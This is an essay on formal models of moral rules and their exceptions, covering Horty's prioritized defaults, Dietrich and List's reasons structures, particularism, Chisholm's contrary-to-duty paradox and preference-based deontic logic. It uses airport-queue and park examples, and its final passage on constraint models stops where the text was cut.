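A standard example in legal philosophy, which goes back to H. L. A. Hart, is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. Suppose an ambulance drives through the park to reach a man who has had a heart attack, and a woman rides through in a motorized wheelchair to look at the ducks. Both may enter. The ambulance endangers people on the paths, so the rule still counts against driving it through, but the man's life matters more. If a road around the park is equally quick, the driver should take it. The woman doesn't need to look for another road because the rule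 doesn't apply to her wheelchair, and wanting to see the ducks is enough reason to enter.

Suppose a model subtracts 100 for taking a vehicle into the park, and adds 500 for saving the man's life and 5 for seeing the ducks. The ambulance scores 400 and may go in, but the wheelchair scores −95 and may not. Reducing the rule's weight to 3 would admit the wheelchair, but also a motorist who gains 4 from a short cut. The modeller could instead set the weight to zero for wheelchairs only. This gives the right verdicts, but the weight now depends on the facts of the case, and a reader can't tell from the number which facts change it or why.

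Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, credit the philosopher John Pollock with first drawing this distinction, in the case of reasons for belief. A rebutting defeater is a stronger reason for a conflicting conclusion, while an undercutting defeater removes the original reason from consideration without supporting the opposite conclusion. If Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird and Rachael tells you that Eric is unreliable, you lose your reason to think that Tweety is a bird, but you gain no reason to think that he isn't. In intermediate cases, new information weakens a reason without removing it. If Rachael says only that Eric has poor eyesight, his word still gives you some reason to think that Tweety is a bird, though perhaps not enough to outweigh Susan's word when she disagrees with him.

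Joseph Raz's exclusionary reasons do the same for action. In Raz's example, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school, and he has promised his wife to consider only what affects the boy's interests. He worries that paying for the school would undermine his support for public education. The promise requires him to leave this worry out of his decision, but does not outweigh it. Raz's protected reasons involve a norm that excludes other reasons, whereas in the park example a fact about the vehicle excludes the norm.

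Queues seem to have both kinds of exception. Awad and colleagues give the example of a customer who has waited at a deli, bought a bowl of soup and then dropped the spoon. It is probably acceptable to fetch another without waiting again, but probably not to go to the front for a soda, even if that takes no longer than asking for tap water, which is usually acceptable. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a set of queue stories that varied how long the person would delay the line, how badly off they would be if they had to wait, and whether they were violating the function of the line. Whether they were violating its function depended partly on whether they had already waited and received what they came for. Delay and need are easy to treat as weights. Having already waited looks more like a condition that determines whether the rule applies, since the customer with the dropped spoon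 has done what the rule requires.

### Horty's prioritized defaults

The philosopher John Horty's theory of reasons covers both kinds of exception. He set it out in the paper *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) and expanded it into a 2012 book of the same name. It adapts default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980 for reasoning with rules that have exceptions, such as "birds fly". A theory of this kind has three parts.

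- W is a set of background facts.
- D is a set of default rules of the form X → Y, where X is a reason for Y.
- < is a priority order, so δ < δ′ means that δ′ is the stronger default.

A scenario S is a set of defaults the agent might rely on. To test S, we sort the defaults in D as follows.

1. A default is triggered if the facts, together with the conclusions of the defaults in S, entail its premise.
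2. It is conflicted if they entail the opposite of its conclusion.
3. It is defeated if some triggered default has higher priority and, given the facts, a conclusion incompatible with its own.
4. It is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario S is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it. An agent with a stable scenario relies on every default she has good reason to rely on, and no others.

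For the traveller with twenty minutes to spare, let the facts be that people are waiting and that going to the front is the only way to catch the flight. The defaults are

δ₁: people are waiting → do not go to the front

δ₂: going to the front is the only way to catch the flight → go to the front

with δ₁ < δ₂. The facts entail both premises, so both defaults are triggered in every scenario.

| Scenario | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Stable? |
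|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | none | δ₁ | δ₂ | no |
| {δ₁} | δ₂ | δ₁ | none | no |
| {δ₂} | δ₁ | δ₁ | δ₂ | yes |
| {δ₁, δ₂} | both | δ₁ | none | no |

In the last row the two conclusions contradict each other. In standard logic a contradiction entails everything, including the opposite of each conclusion, so both defaults are conflicted. The only stable scenario is {δ₂}, and the traveller should go to the front.

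To handle the consultant with three hours to spare, the theory needs a third default, δ₃, which makes profit a reason to go to the front and ranks below δ₁. She can catch her flight without jumping the queue, so δ₂ is not triggered, δ₁ defeats δ₃, and she must wait. When the lane for late passengers opens, going to the front is no longer the only way to catch the flight, so δ₂ is no longer triggered and δ₁ rules out going to the front. The traveller may then wait or take the lane. The verdict depends on the available options because the premise of δ₂ mentions them, so the theory passes test 3, provided that whoever wrote the premise thought to include the word "only".

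Stability alone is not always enough. A default can have the same premise and conclusion, such as "if the officer waved her on, then the officer waved her on". A scenario containing only this default is stable even if no fact supports the premise, because the default's own conclusion triggers it. Horty therefore also requires that a scenario can be built up from the facts, using at each step only defaults that the facts and earlier conclusions trigger. The scenario {δ₂} meets this requirement.

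The table contains the defeated reason as well as the verdict. Although δ₂ defeats δ₁, the other people in the queue are still a reason for the traveller not to go to the front, and a model that lists defeated reasons can report this.

### An obligation where there should be a permission

The verdict is too strong. Under δ₂, the traveller should go to the front, which makes waiting wrong. But surely she may wait and miss her flight if she prefers. A default strong enough to defeat the rule also requires her to do what the rule forbids.

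One way to avoid this is to remove the priority between δ₁ and δ₂, which leaves the theory with two stable scenarios, {δ₁} and {δ₂}. Thomason (2012), reviewing Horty's book, describes two ways to derive obligations from them. The credulous approach derives obligations from each stable scenario separately, so the traveller ought to go to the front and also ought not to. The sceptical approach derives only the obligations that follow from every stable scenario, so the traveller has no obligation either way and may go to the front or not. The consultant must still wait, because δ₁ still defeats δ₃.

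This gets the verdicts right, but perhaps for the wrong reason. Nair and Horty describe two kinds of case in which neither of two conflicting reasons is stronger. In the first, from Jean-Paul Sartre, a student in the Second World War must either join the Free French or stay with his mother, and his reasons seem impossible to compare. In the second, you have accidentally promised a private dinner tonight to each of two identical twins, and the reasons are equally strong. The traveller's case is different from both, because she knows how catching her flight compares with keeping her place in the queue, and she may give up something of her own. Lazar's distinction fits her better, since missing the flight has enough justifying strength to make queue-jumping permissible but not enough requiring strength to make it compulsory. The basic version of the theory cannot express this distinction because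 it gives each default only one place in the priority order.

### A default that removes another

Now suppose that the traveller had already reached the front of the queue when an officer sent her away to empty her water bottle. We can add

δ₄: she has already waited her turn → δ₁ is out

and change the first step of the algorithm so that a default cannot be triggered if the scenario entails that it is out. Let the facts be that people are waiting and that she has already waited. Nothing conflicts with δ₄, so a scenario that leaves it out is not stable. Any scenario that includes it removes δ₁. The only stable scenario is therefore {δ₄}, which contains no conclusion about going to the front, and she may do as she likes.

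If the traveller is also the consultant, δ₃ is triggered as well and the stable scenario becomes {δ₃, δ₄}. Her profit, which could not defeat the rule before, is now sufficient reason to go to the front. The wheelchair case works the same way. An ordinary pleasure cannot outweigh the ban on vehicles, but it doesn't need to once the ban no longer applies.

Another default can remove an excluding one. If the man who sent her away was not an officer but another passenger playing a joke, δ₄ may be excluded, and δ₁ then applies again. Thomason points out that a cautious reasoner who ignores a doubtful default will accept a conclusion that a less cautious one rejects if the ignored default would have removed another. For example, an engineer who deletes δ₄ because it is doubtful makes the machine stricter about queues, perhaps unintentionally.

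Pollock and Horty disagree about whether a weak reason can exclude a strong one. Pollock requires an undercutter to be at least as strong as the reason it removes, and Horty drops this requirement. Nair and Horty acknowledge that it seems odd for Rachael to be able to discredit Eric when she is less reliable than he is. But Eric is talking about a bird and Rachael is talking about Eric, so it is hard to see why the relative strength of their statements should matter. If a trainee at the airport exempts someone from the director's rule, Pollock's requirement could block the exemption, whereas Horty's theory would not unless a further default dealt with the trainee's authority.

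### Where priorities come from and why they do not add up

So far δ₁ < δ₂ has been an assumption. Nair and Horty list several sources of priority. A more specific reason usually takes precedence, so the fact that Tweety is a penguin overrides the fact that he is a bird. A meteorologist's forecast has priority over a passer-by's because it is more reliable. Authority also matters among reasons for action, so a colonel's orders override a major's. People also argue about priorities, particularly in court. Horty's theory allows for this with defaults whose conclusions are priorities, such as "this is a national law and that is a state law → this one ranks higher". The agent then works out the priorities by the same kind of reasoning that they guide.

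None of these sources settles the case at the airport, because a missed flight is not a more specific fact than a queue, and an authority may not have ruled on the matter. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes learning the order from people. It gives a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from rewards, a set of Horty's defaults and a ranking of them. The defaults filter out impermissible actions before the agent chooses, and human feedback on particular cases updates both the defaults and the ranking. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) lets the ranking vary with the situation, for example with how well the agent can expect to fulfil one obligation while complying with another. The aim is for a moral authority's feedback to guide the agent entirely, without fixed settings that contain hidden moral assumptions.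 Moral assumptions are still needed, since any threshold for what counts as fulfilling an obligation goes into the premise of a default, but the authority now has to supply them.

Defaults are also hard to learn. If an officer lets a late traveller through, this might be an exception to the rule about queues, or it might be evidence that the airport has no such rule. Thomason doubts that anyone can say in general how to tell an exception from disconfirming evidence. We have good models of how people learn probabilities, but a default is not a probability, even a very high one.

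A priority order also cannot combine reasons. Nair and Horty describe Max, who is invited to a distant relative's wedding at an inconvenient time. He would not go just to see his aunt Olive, or just to see his aunt Petunia, but he would go to see them both. In a theory with one default for each aunt and one for the inconvenience, the inconvenience default defeats each of the other two separately, so Max stays at home. Weights handle this case easily because the values of the two visits add up. One can add a fourth default for the presence of both aunts and rank it above the inconvenience default, but nothing in the theory justifies that ranking.

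Adding reasons together isn't always right either. Two symptoms may each suggest a different disease for which the same drug is appropriate, but together suggest a third disease for which it is not. Nair and Horty know of no successful account of when reasons combine and how strong the combination is. A modeller who uses defaults for the airport case must therefore anticipate combinations. A passenger with a crying baby, a bad knee and a rather tight connection might have a good case for going ahead of the queue, even if none of these reasons would be enough alone.

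### Which properties matter, and how

Dietrich and List start with the options instead of the rules, and ask which properties of the options matter. K is again the whole context of choice, which can include who the agent is. They distinguish three kinds of property.

An option property depends only on the option. A vegetarian dish is vegetarian whatever else is on the menu. A context property, such as the menu having at least two dishes, depends only on the context. A relational property depends on both. For example, the same dish can have the most calories on one menu but not on another.

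A moral theory then has two parts, which together make up what Dietrich and List call a reasons structure. The first is a function N that gives the set of relevant properties N(K) for each context. N(x, K) is the set of those properties that option x has. The second is a weighing relation ⊵ between sets of properties, where S ⊵ S′ means that S at least weakly outweighs S′. An option is permissible if its relevant properties at least weakly outweigh those of every available option:

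R(K) = {x available in K : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every y available in K}.

Modelling Sen's guest, who may take any slice of cake except the biggest, requires only one relevant property. Let P be the property of not being the biggest slice on offer, and let {P} strictly outweigh the empty set. Equal sets count as tied.

| Slices on offer | Big | Medium | Small | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
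| Big, medium, small | ∅ | {P} | {P} | medium, small |
| Medium, small | – | ∅ | {P} | small |

A ranking of sets of properties gives both verdicts, which no ranking of the slices can do. The medium slice has P only when the big slice is on the plate, while {P} ranks above ∅ whether or not the big slice is there.

A relational property can also remove an apparent cycle in preferences. In an example based on Larry Temkin's work, one can cure a young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Suppose total welfare is 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 respectively. Many people would choose the second option over the first and the third over the second, because total welfare is higher. But they would choose the first over the third, because it seems disrespectful to let someone die for the sake of very slight benefits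 to others. Dietrich and List make this disrespect a property of an option that imposes a vastly greater loss on somebody than any loss it prevents. Helping the billions has this property only when curing the dying person is also possible. Every set of properties without disrespect outweighs every set with it, and otherwise the set with more welfare outweighs the other. This weighing relation is transitive and yields all three choices. When all three options are available, the second ranks highest, because the third is disrespectful and the first does less good.

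Since the context includes the agent, properties can also be relative to the agent. In Bernard Williams's story, an army captain is about to kill ten innocent people and offers to spare nine of them if Jim, a passer-by, kills the remaining one. The relevant property might be that the option involves killing by the person who is choosing. When Jim chooses, his killing one person has this property and the captain's killing ten does not. The captain's killing ten would have it if the captain were choosing. The same property and weighing relation therefore imply that Jim must refuse the offer and that the captain must not shoot, which satisfies test 4 without a separate ranking for each agent.

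The framework leaves open how the weighing relation determines what is permissible, and that choice has to be made on moral grounds. The threshold constraint discussed earlier put waiting, jumping one queue and jumping both in a cycle, so the formula above permits none of them. Dietrich and List also consider a rule that permits the options that defeat or tie with the largest number of available options. In the cycle, each option ties with itself and defeats one other, so this rule permits all three, including jumping both queues.

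### The same verdicts from different reasons

A reasons structure can represent both kinds of exception. Let V be the property of taking a vehicle into the park and L the property of saving a life. Suppose {L} outweighs {V, L}, which outweighs ∅, which outweighs {V}. Then the ambulance may drive through the park when there is no other way, but must take the road around it if that is equally quick. The rule still counts, and the weighing relation determines when it is outweighed. For the wheelchair, V is not in N(K), so riding through the park and staying outside both have an empty set of relevant properties.

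But another structure gives the same verdicts. We can keep V relevant in every context, add the context property C, that the agent is using a wheelchair, and let {V, C} and {C} tie. The woman may again ride through or stay outside, but now the rule is always relevant and makes no difference when C is present. Dietrich and List show that if a theory has a reason-based representation in which the relevant properties change from one context to another, it also has one with the same verdicts in which they stay the same. However, features of the context may then have to become relevant themselves.

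A list of verdicts, even one covering every possible context, therefore cannot establish that a fact switched a rule off. Dietrich and List call this the underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content and compare it with W. V. Quine's point that different scientific theories can fit all the same observations. This matters for test 7, which concerns the reason for a verdict. A reasons structure records a reason, but someone who builds it only from verdicts has no grounds for thinking it is the right one. To find out, one would have to ask people why they judged as they did, and perhaps what they would feel sorry about afterwards.

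The two structures do differ in form. Adding C to both sides of a comparison changes the result, since ∅ outweighs {V} but {C} only ties with {V, C}. Dietrich and List call a weighing relation atomistic if such additions never change the result and holistic if they sometimes do. The simplest atomistic method gives every property a fixed weight and adds up the weights. V would then need a negative weight for the ambulance and a weight of zero for the wheelchair. This is a more general form of the problem with a single number.

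The framework becomes as empty as a ranking of options redescribed by their contexts if it allows properties such as "being option x in context K". Dietrich and List reply that a modeller must first decide which properties could matter morally, for instance by requiring them to be natural, simple or salient to people. Choosing these properties therefore involves much of the moral judgement.

### Schwarz on properties and reasons

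In his blog post *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Wolfgang Schwarz presses this point against Dietrich and List's broader theory of how reasons determine preferences. He regards it as a version of multi-attribute utility theory, which evaluates options by their combinations of attributes, except that the context selects which attributes count. He likes that theory, but denies that it explains what a reason is. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model that selects only the colour of the cup predicts your preference perfectly, although the colour is not one of your reasons. Dietrich and List could stipulate that the selected properties are the ones that are reasons, but then they would be defining selection in terms of reasons and could not use it to explain what a reason is.

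Their 2017 paper partly answers this by limiting which properties are admissible, but the colour of a cup is as simple and salient as its taste. Swapping the cups seems more promising, since you would still want the coffee. But the relevant properties can change with the context, so a modeller who insists on colour could select redness when the coffee is in the red cup and blueness when it is in the blue one. Requiring the same option properties to matter in every context would prevent this, but it would also rule out the treatment of the cake, which needs a relational property.

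Schwarz's second example is a person who carries an umbrella because it is raining. The rain is a good reason to carry it, but what she ultimately cares about is staying warm and dry. He concludes that reasons play two roles. Some describe what matters, and others are facts suggesting that an option will promote what matters. Dietrich and List model only the first kind. This seems right, and it distinguishes them from Horty, whose defaults can express both. "It is raining → carry an umbrella" is an ordinary default, and so is "her flight leaves in twenty minutes → let her through". But neither default records that the point is to stay dry or to catch the flight, and a machine given only the second might let her through after the airline had cancelled the flight.

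### The particularist's doubt

Everything so far assumes that someone can write the exceptions down, which moral particularists doubt. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known of them, holds that a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the opposite side. For example, an act's illegality is usually a reason against it. But if the law interferes in a part of private life that it should leave alone, the act's illegality may be a reason to do it in protest.

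This view, called the holism of reasons, does not by itself show that there are no moral principles. Two defaults can reproduce Dancy's example. One treats illegality as a reason not to act. The other applies to laws that intrude on private life. It removes the first default and treats illegality as a reason to act. This list of defaults is finite and general, yet it lets illegality count against acting in some cases and for acting in others. According to Thomason, Horty defends a more moderate position than Dancy's on similar grounds. Vayrynen (2004) likewise argues in *Particularism and Default Reasons* that the idea of default reasons does not favour particularists over their opponents.

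Particularists also make a stronger claim. According to Berker's *Particular Reasons* (2007), they deny that one can state in finite terms when a feature gives rise to a reason, or how the reasons present in a case combine. If they are right, any finite set of defaults will sometimes give the wrong answer. Dietrich and List's framework can still represent a particularist's verdicts in principle, because it doesn't require N or the weighing relation to have a finite description. The weighing relation would be holistic, and the relevant properties would change from case to case. But nobody could write out such a representation or load it into a machine.

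It is hard to prove that no finite list would be enough, and the evidence is mostly that new cases keep turning up. In 1958 Lon Fuller asked Hart about patriots who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The defaults for ambulances and wheelchairs don't cover this case. The natural response is to appeal to the rule's purpose, as with the function of the line in the stories about queues. A default that lifted the ban for any vehicle that endangered nobody would cover the truck, the wheelchair and a child's pedal car. But it would also admit a caravan whose owner plans to stay by the pond all summer, so the modeller would need another default for caravans.

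## What is owed after a rule is broken

Suppose the consultant with three hours to spare has pushed in anyway, with no excuse. She should now apologize, or perhaps go back to her place, and she certainly shouldn't push past ten more people. A model can represent this only if it ranks the options that break the rule against one another. A contrary-to-duty obligation is one that applies because somebody has broken another obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples: a guilty person should confess, and a borrower who returns library books late must pay a fine.

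### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about a man whose neighbours need his help.

1. He ought to go and help them.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

These sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. The man should have gone, but since he isn't going, he should at least not leave his neighbours waiting.

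Standard deontic logic adds an operator O, "it ought to be that", to ordinary logic. Its semantics divides possible worlds into ideal ones and the rest, and Op is true when p is true in every ideal world. At least one world is ideal, so Op and O¬p cannot both be true. Let h mean that the man goes to help and t that he tells his neighbours he is coming. Then "he ought to go" is Oh, and "he does not go" is ¬h. In *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, Loewer and Belzer (1983) go through the translations of the two conditional sentences and find that no combination works.

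| Sentence | Translation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If he goes, he tells them | O(h → t) | with Oh, implies Ot |
| If he goes, he tells them | h → Ot | follows from ¬h |
| If he does not go, he does not tell them | ¬h → O¬t | with ¬h, implies O¬t |
| If he does not go, he does not tell them | O(¬h → ¬t) | follows from Oh |

Choosing O(h → t) and ¬h → O¬t gives both Ot and O¬t, which is a contradiction. The other two translations are redundant, because in this logic "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. The man does not go, so "if he goes, he ought to tell them" is true, and so is "if he goes, he ought to burn down their barn". Similarly, he goes in every ideal world, so any sentence that begins "if he does not go" is true in every ideal world.

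Allowing contradictory obligations does not help. If both t and ¬t had to be true in every ideal world, there could be no ideal worlds, and everything would be obligatory. Broken promises raise a milder problem, which logicians call the pragmatic oddity. If you ought to keep a promise and, having broken it, ought to apologize, it follows in standard deontic logic that you ought both to keep the promise and to apologize for not keeping it.

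### Ranking the worlds where the rule is broken

Nobody breaks a promise in an ideal world, so ideal worlds offer no guidance on what to do after breaking one. David Lewis has a similar example in a 1974 essay that appears in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy* (Lewis 2000). It ought not to be that you are robbed, and so it ought not to be that you are robbed and then helped. But given that you have been robbed, you ought to be helped. Lewis concludes that logicians need degrees of value, not just a division between ideal and non-ideal worlds. Bengt Hansson had proposed a semantics of this kind in 1969, and Lewis gave his own in 1973. In its simplest form,

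O(B/A) is true when B is true in all the best worlds where A is true.

An unconditional obligation is the special case in which A excludes no worlds. *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Parent, 2021) applies this to Chisholm's puzzle with four worlds, listed here from best to worst.

| World | Does he go? | Does he tell them he is coming? |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | yes | yes |
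| w₂ | yes | no |
| w₃ | no | no |
| w₄ | no | yes |

We can now check each sentence.

- O(h): the best world is w₁, and he goes in w₁.
- O(t/h): he goes in w₁ and w₂. The better of these is w₁, where he tells them.
- O(¬t/¬h): he stays at home in w₃ and w₄. The better of these is w₃, where he does not tell them.
- ¬h: he stays at home in w₃ and w₄, so if either is the actual world, all four sentences are true.

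None of the sentences is redundant either. Swapping w₃ and w₄ makes only the third sentence false, and swapping w₁ and w₂ makes only the second false. Moving w₃ to the top makes only the first false.

The method works because it blocks two inferences. The man ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, since he does so in w₁, but it doesn't follow that he ought to tell them given that he stays at home, because an obligation can lapse when we add a condition. We also can't infer O(¬t), that he ought not to tell them, from O(¬t/¬h) and the fact that he stays at home.

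Sometimes there is no best world. Suppose you owe compensation for a broken promise, and a larger payment is always better. Lewis therefore makes O(B/A) true when some world with both A and B ranks above every world with A but not B. Under this definition, you ought to pay more than £10, more than £20, and so on for every sum, but you cannot satisfy all of these obligations.

### From a list of rules to a ranking

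It would be tedious to rank worlds one at a time. In *Priority Structures in Deontic Logic* (2014), Johan van Benthem, Davide Grossi and Fenrong Liu combine Hansson's conditional with a priority ordering of explicit statements. For a simple list of rules, we compare two worlds by finding the most important rule that one keeps and the other breaks. The world that keeps it is better. Two rules are enough for Chisholm's case:

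1. He goes to help.
2. He tells his neighbours he is coming if he is, and not otherwise.

| World | Rule about helping | Rule about telling |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | kept | kept |
| w₂ | kept | broken |
| w₃ | broken | kept |
| w₄ | broken | broken |

This is a lexicographic order with one criterion for each rule, and it ranks the four worlds as before. If we reverse the priority of the rules, w₂ and w₃ change places, but all of Chisholm's sentences stay true. The priority matters only in other circumstances, such as when the telephone is dead and the man can only go unannounced (w₂) or stay at home in silence (w₃). He should go if the rule about helping comes first and stay if the rule about telling does. Most people would surely say that he should go, but Chisholm's four sentences don't imply it.

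Van Benthem, Grossi and Liu also distinguish changes in information from changes in the norms. If we learn that the man will not go, we set aside w₁ and w₂ but keep the ranking, so he still does wrong by staying at home. If his neighbours release him from his duty, we delete the rule about helping. Then w₁ and w₃ become equally good, and he does nothing wrong by staying at home.

### When a conditional obligation becomes an actual one

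A man sitting at home wants an unconditional answer about whether to telephone his neighbours, and logicians disagree about how to derive one from conditional obligations. Under factual detachment, O(¬t/¬h) and the fact that he is not going imply that he ought not to tell them. Under deontic detachment, O(t/h) and the fact that he ought to go imply that he ought to tell them. Accepting both brings back the contradiction. Lewis's semantics validates only deontic detachment, and other systems validate only factual detachment.

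Loewer and Belzer argue that obligations change over time. In their version, Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother, and to call ahead if she buys it. The ranking covers possible histories of the world, and at any moment the actual obligation is to bring about one of the best histories still attainable. Arabella ought to buy the ticket and call while she can still buy it, but once it is too late, she ought not to call. These obligations hold at different times, so they do not conflict. *On Chisholm's paradox* similarly concludes in its abstract that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can "get to" from this one. Tying obligations to what is still attainable also avoids the pragmatic oddity, because by the time you ought to apologize for breaking a promise, you can no longer keep it.

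The solution is less satisfactory if the call comes before the journey, as it naturally does in Chisholm's story. Suppose the man could still go but has firmly decided not to. The best attainable history is the one in which he calls and goes, so he ought to call. But if he calls, his neighbours will wait for him in vain.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones avoid this result by distinguishing ideal obligations from actual ones, which take the agent's decisions as fixed. The man then has an ideal obligation to go and to tell his neighbours he is coming, but an actual obligation not to tell them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes obligations too easy to escape. If only actual obligations are meant to guide action, he frees himself from the duty to go by deciding not to, even though he could still change his mind. The objection seems right about the duty to go, but telling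 the neighbours he is coming would still mislead them if he doesn't. Perhaps he should treat his decision as open when he considers whether to go, and as fixed when he considers whether to tell them. A machine that always treated its own plans as fixed could escape any rule by planning to break it.

Further facts can also defeat an obligation after its condition has been met. *The Logic of Conditional Obligation*, by Bas van Fraassen, discusses Lawrence Powers's example of John Doe, who has violated one duty and now ought to marry Suzy Mae. But he has also shot her, so he cannot. Loewer and Belzer therefore allow detachment only from a condition that is "ethically sufficient", meaning that once it is settled, no other fact would alter the verdict. They apply this to a legal case in which a man murdered his grandfather and stood to inherit under the grandfather's valid will. The court ruled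 that he should not inherit. The will's validity was a reason for him to inherit, but it was not ethically sufficient.

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) takes a simpler approach using answer set programming, a kind of logic programming. It treats an obligation as a constraint rather than a premise for further conclusions, so such a program would not derive "he ought to call" from "he ought to go."

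Loewer and Belzer also point out that many rankings can fit all the actual obligations in a single history. Identifying a unique ranking would require knowing the obligations in histories that never happened. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn a ranking by watching people behave well. For example, a man who always helps his neighbours provides no evidence about whether w₃ is better than w₄.

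### Conflicts that vanish or spread

Suppose the telephone is dead and neither of the man's two rules has priority. We might then count one world as at least as good as another only if the other also breaks every rule that the first one breaks. Since w₂ and w₃ break different rules, they are incomparable, and what the man ought to do depends on the exact definition of O(B/A).

| O(B/A) is true when | Obligations, given that he cannot tell them |
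|---|---|
| B is true in every A-world that no other A-world beats | neither to go nor to stay |
| B is true in every A-world at least as good as all the others | to go, to stay, and to do everything else |
| some world with A and B has no A-world without B at least as good as it | to go and to stay, but not to do everything |

Under the first definition, w₂ and w₃ both count as best, so the conflict disappears, as it would under any complete ranking. Under the second, no world counts as best, so any statement about all the best worlds is true. It follows that the man ought even to tell his neighbours he is coming, which is impossible.

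The third definition keeps both obligations without letting the conflict affect other obligations. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, adopts a version of it for this reason. Under this definition, however, separate obligations do not always combine. If the man ought to bring food and ought to bring blankets, the logic does not guarantee that he ought to bring both.

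Logics without an explicit ranking can have similar problems. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) examines the axioms that Carmo and Jones revised several times between 1997 and 2022. Its argument uses the example of James, who is taking an exam with possible grades A, B, C, D and F. Given that he gets an A or a B, it ought to be an A, and given that he gets a C or a D, it ought to be a C.

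1. In each of these two situations, his grade ought to be "A or C".
2. So given that he gets A, B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C".
3. If we rule out an A, "A or C" is still possible, so it remains obligatory.
4. So given that he gets B, C or D, it ought to be a C.

James should therefore aim for a C even when he could get a B. Kjos-Hanssen checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. He also proved that in any finite model of the full 1997 axioms, the only possible substantive obligation is to avoid one particular world.

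Hansson's semantics blocks the argument at the third step. If the grades rank in the usual order, "A or C" is obligatory at first only because A is the best grade. Once an A is impossible, the best remaining grade is a B, so James ought to get a B. An obligation carries over to a narrower set of possibilities if that set still includes some of the best worlds, but not merely because the obligation could still be fulfilled.

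### Exceptions are not violations

John Horty raised a different objection to preference semantics, that its ranking of worlds treats an exception to a rule as if it were a violation. Suppose you ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. Then nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds, but people do in the best worlds with asparagus. It follows that the best worlds contain no asparagus, so you ought not to be served any. By the same reasoning, if passengers ought not to go to the front but should when an officer waves them on, officers ought not to wave anybody on.

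The reverse mistake is also possible. "If you kill, kill gently" is more specific than "do not kill". If specific rules always overrode general ones, a killer could comply with morality by killing gently. Parent therefore lets one rule override another only if three conditions hold.

- The two rules require incompatible things.
- The overriding rule has a more specific condition.
- One could comply with the general rule while that condition holds.

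A specific rule can override a general one only if the situation it covers can arise without breaking the general rule. You can be served asparagus without eating with your fingers, so the rule that you should eat asparagus with your fingers can override the general rule against eating that way. The rule that if you kill, you should kill gently applies only when you break the rule against killing, so it can't override that rule.

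A rule then counts as broken only if no overriding rule applies. Eating asparagus with your fingers breaks no rule, so it is as good as eating soup with a spoon, and there is no longer an obligation to avoid asparagus. But some worlds where you eat with your fingers are now as good as any world where you don't, so the general obligation not to eat with your fingers disappears. Parent restores it by adding a second ranking, which orders worlds by how normal they are.

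| Situation | Normality | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| No asparagus, no fingers | normal | none |
| No asparagus, fingers | normal | the general rule |
| Asparagus, fingers | less normal | none |
| Asparagus, no fingers | less normal | the asparagus rule |

To test whether you ought to do something, Parent compares the most normal worlds where you do it with the most normal worlds where you don't. For the general rule, these worlds are the first two rows, and keeping your fingers out of your food is better. For the asparagus rule, only the last two rows matter, and using your fingers is better. Whether you ought to avoid asparagus depends on all four rows. The best asparagus world breaks no rule, so you have no obligation to avoid asparagus.

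This solves Horty's problem, but only if exceptions are unusual. If officers waved on half the passengers at an airport, and the modeller counted being waved on as just as normal as not being waved on, there would again be no general obligation to wait. There would still be an obligation to wait given that no officer had waved you on, and that may be enough.

A logic should also keep the broken rule in force after a violation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard to distinguish a violated obligation from a defeated one in some logics for rules with exceptions. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) discusses a manager who ought to review a budget and, if she does not review it, ought not to submit it. When she fails to review it, the obligation not to submit it applies, but the obligation to review it still holds when we set her failure aside.

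### How grave the wrong is and how bad the results are

A single ranking of the options that break a rule has to combine how wrong each option is with how much harm it does, and the less harmful option can be the more wrong one. Suppose the consultant has pushed in and someone asks her why. If she admits that she had no reason, the argument will hold up the queue for ten minutes. If she claims that an officer sent her, nobody will check and nobody will lose any more time. The lie is a second wrong, but the admission has worse results. As with the better-but-wrong acts discussed earlier, a single ranking does not show whether an option ranks higher because it is less wrong or because it does less harm. A model that recorded wrongness and harm separately would again need a weight or a lexicographic order to determine what she ought to do.

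The late traveller is a harder case, because she was right to go to the front. If we rank going to the front and apologizing above going without a word, she ought to apologize given that she goes. But she also ought to have her passport ready given that she goes, and that obligation has the same form. We can recognize the consultant's apology as a response to wrongdoing because she ought not to have pushed in at all, but the traveller broke no obligation that the ranking contains. Parent's definition of a violation doesn't help, because if her lateness triggers an overriding rule, the queue rule no longer counts as broken. That is the right result for a passenger whom an officer waves on, who owes nobody an apology, but the late traveller does owe one.

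A priority list does somewhat better. If catching the flight comes first, respecting the queue second, and apologizing after jumping it third, her best option is to go to the front and apologize. Doing so still counts under the list as breaking the rule about queues.

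## Constraints and conditional preference networks

The rankings so far have covered only a few options, but ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible outcomes, and twenty give more than a million. Nobody can rank that many by hand, so artificial intelligence researchers use compact models, which store a few short statements and derive the ranking from them. In 2017, Loreggia and colleagues proposed writing ethical theories in two such formats, constraints and conditional preference networks.

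### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint specifies which combinations of values some variables may take. Suppose the airport problem has three variables: the traveller's choice (front, wait or lane), the time until her flight (short or long) and the lane for late passengers (open or closed). Three constraints forbid

- going to the front when the time is long
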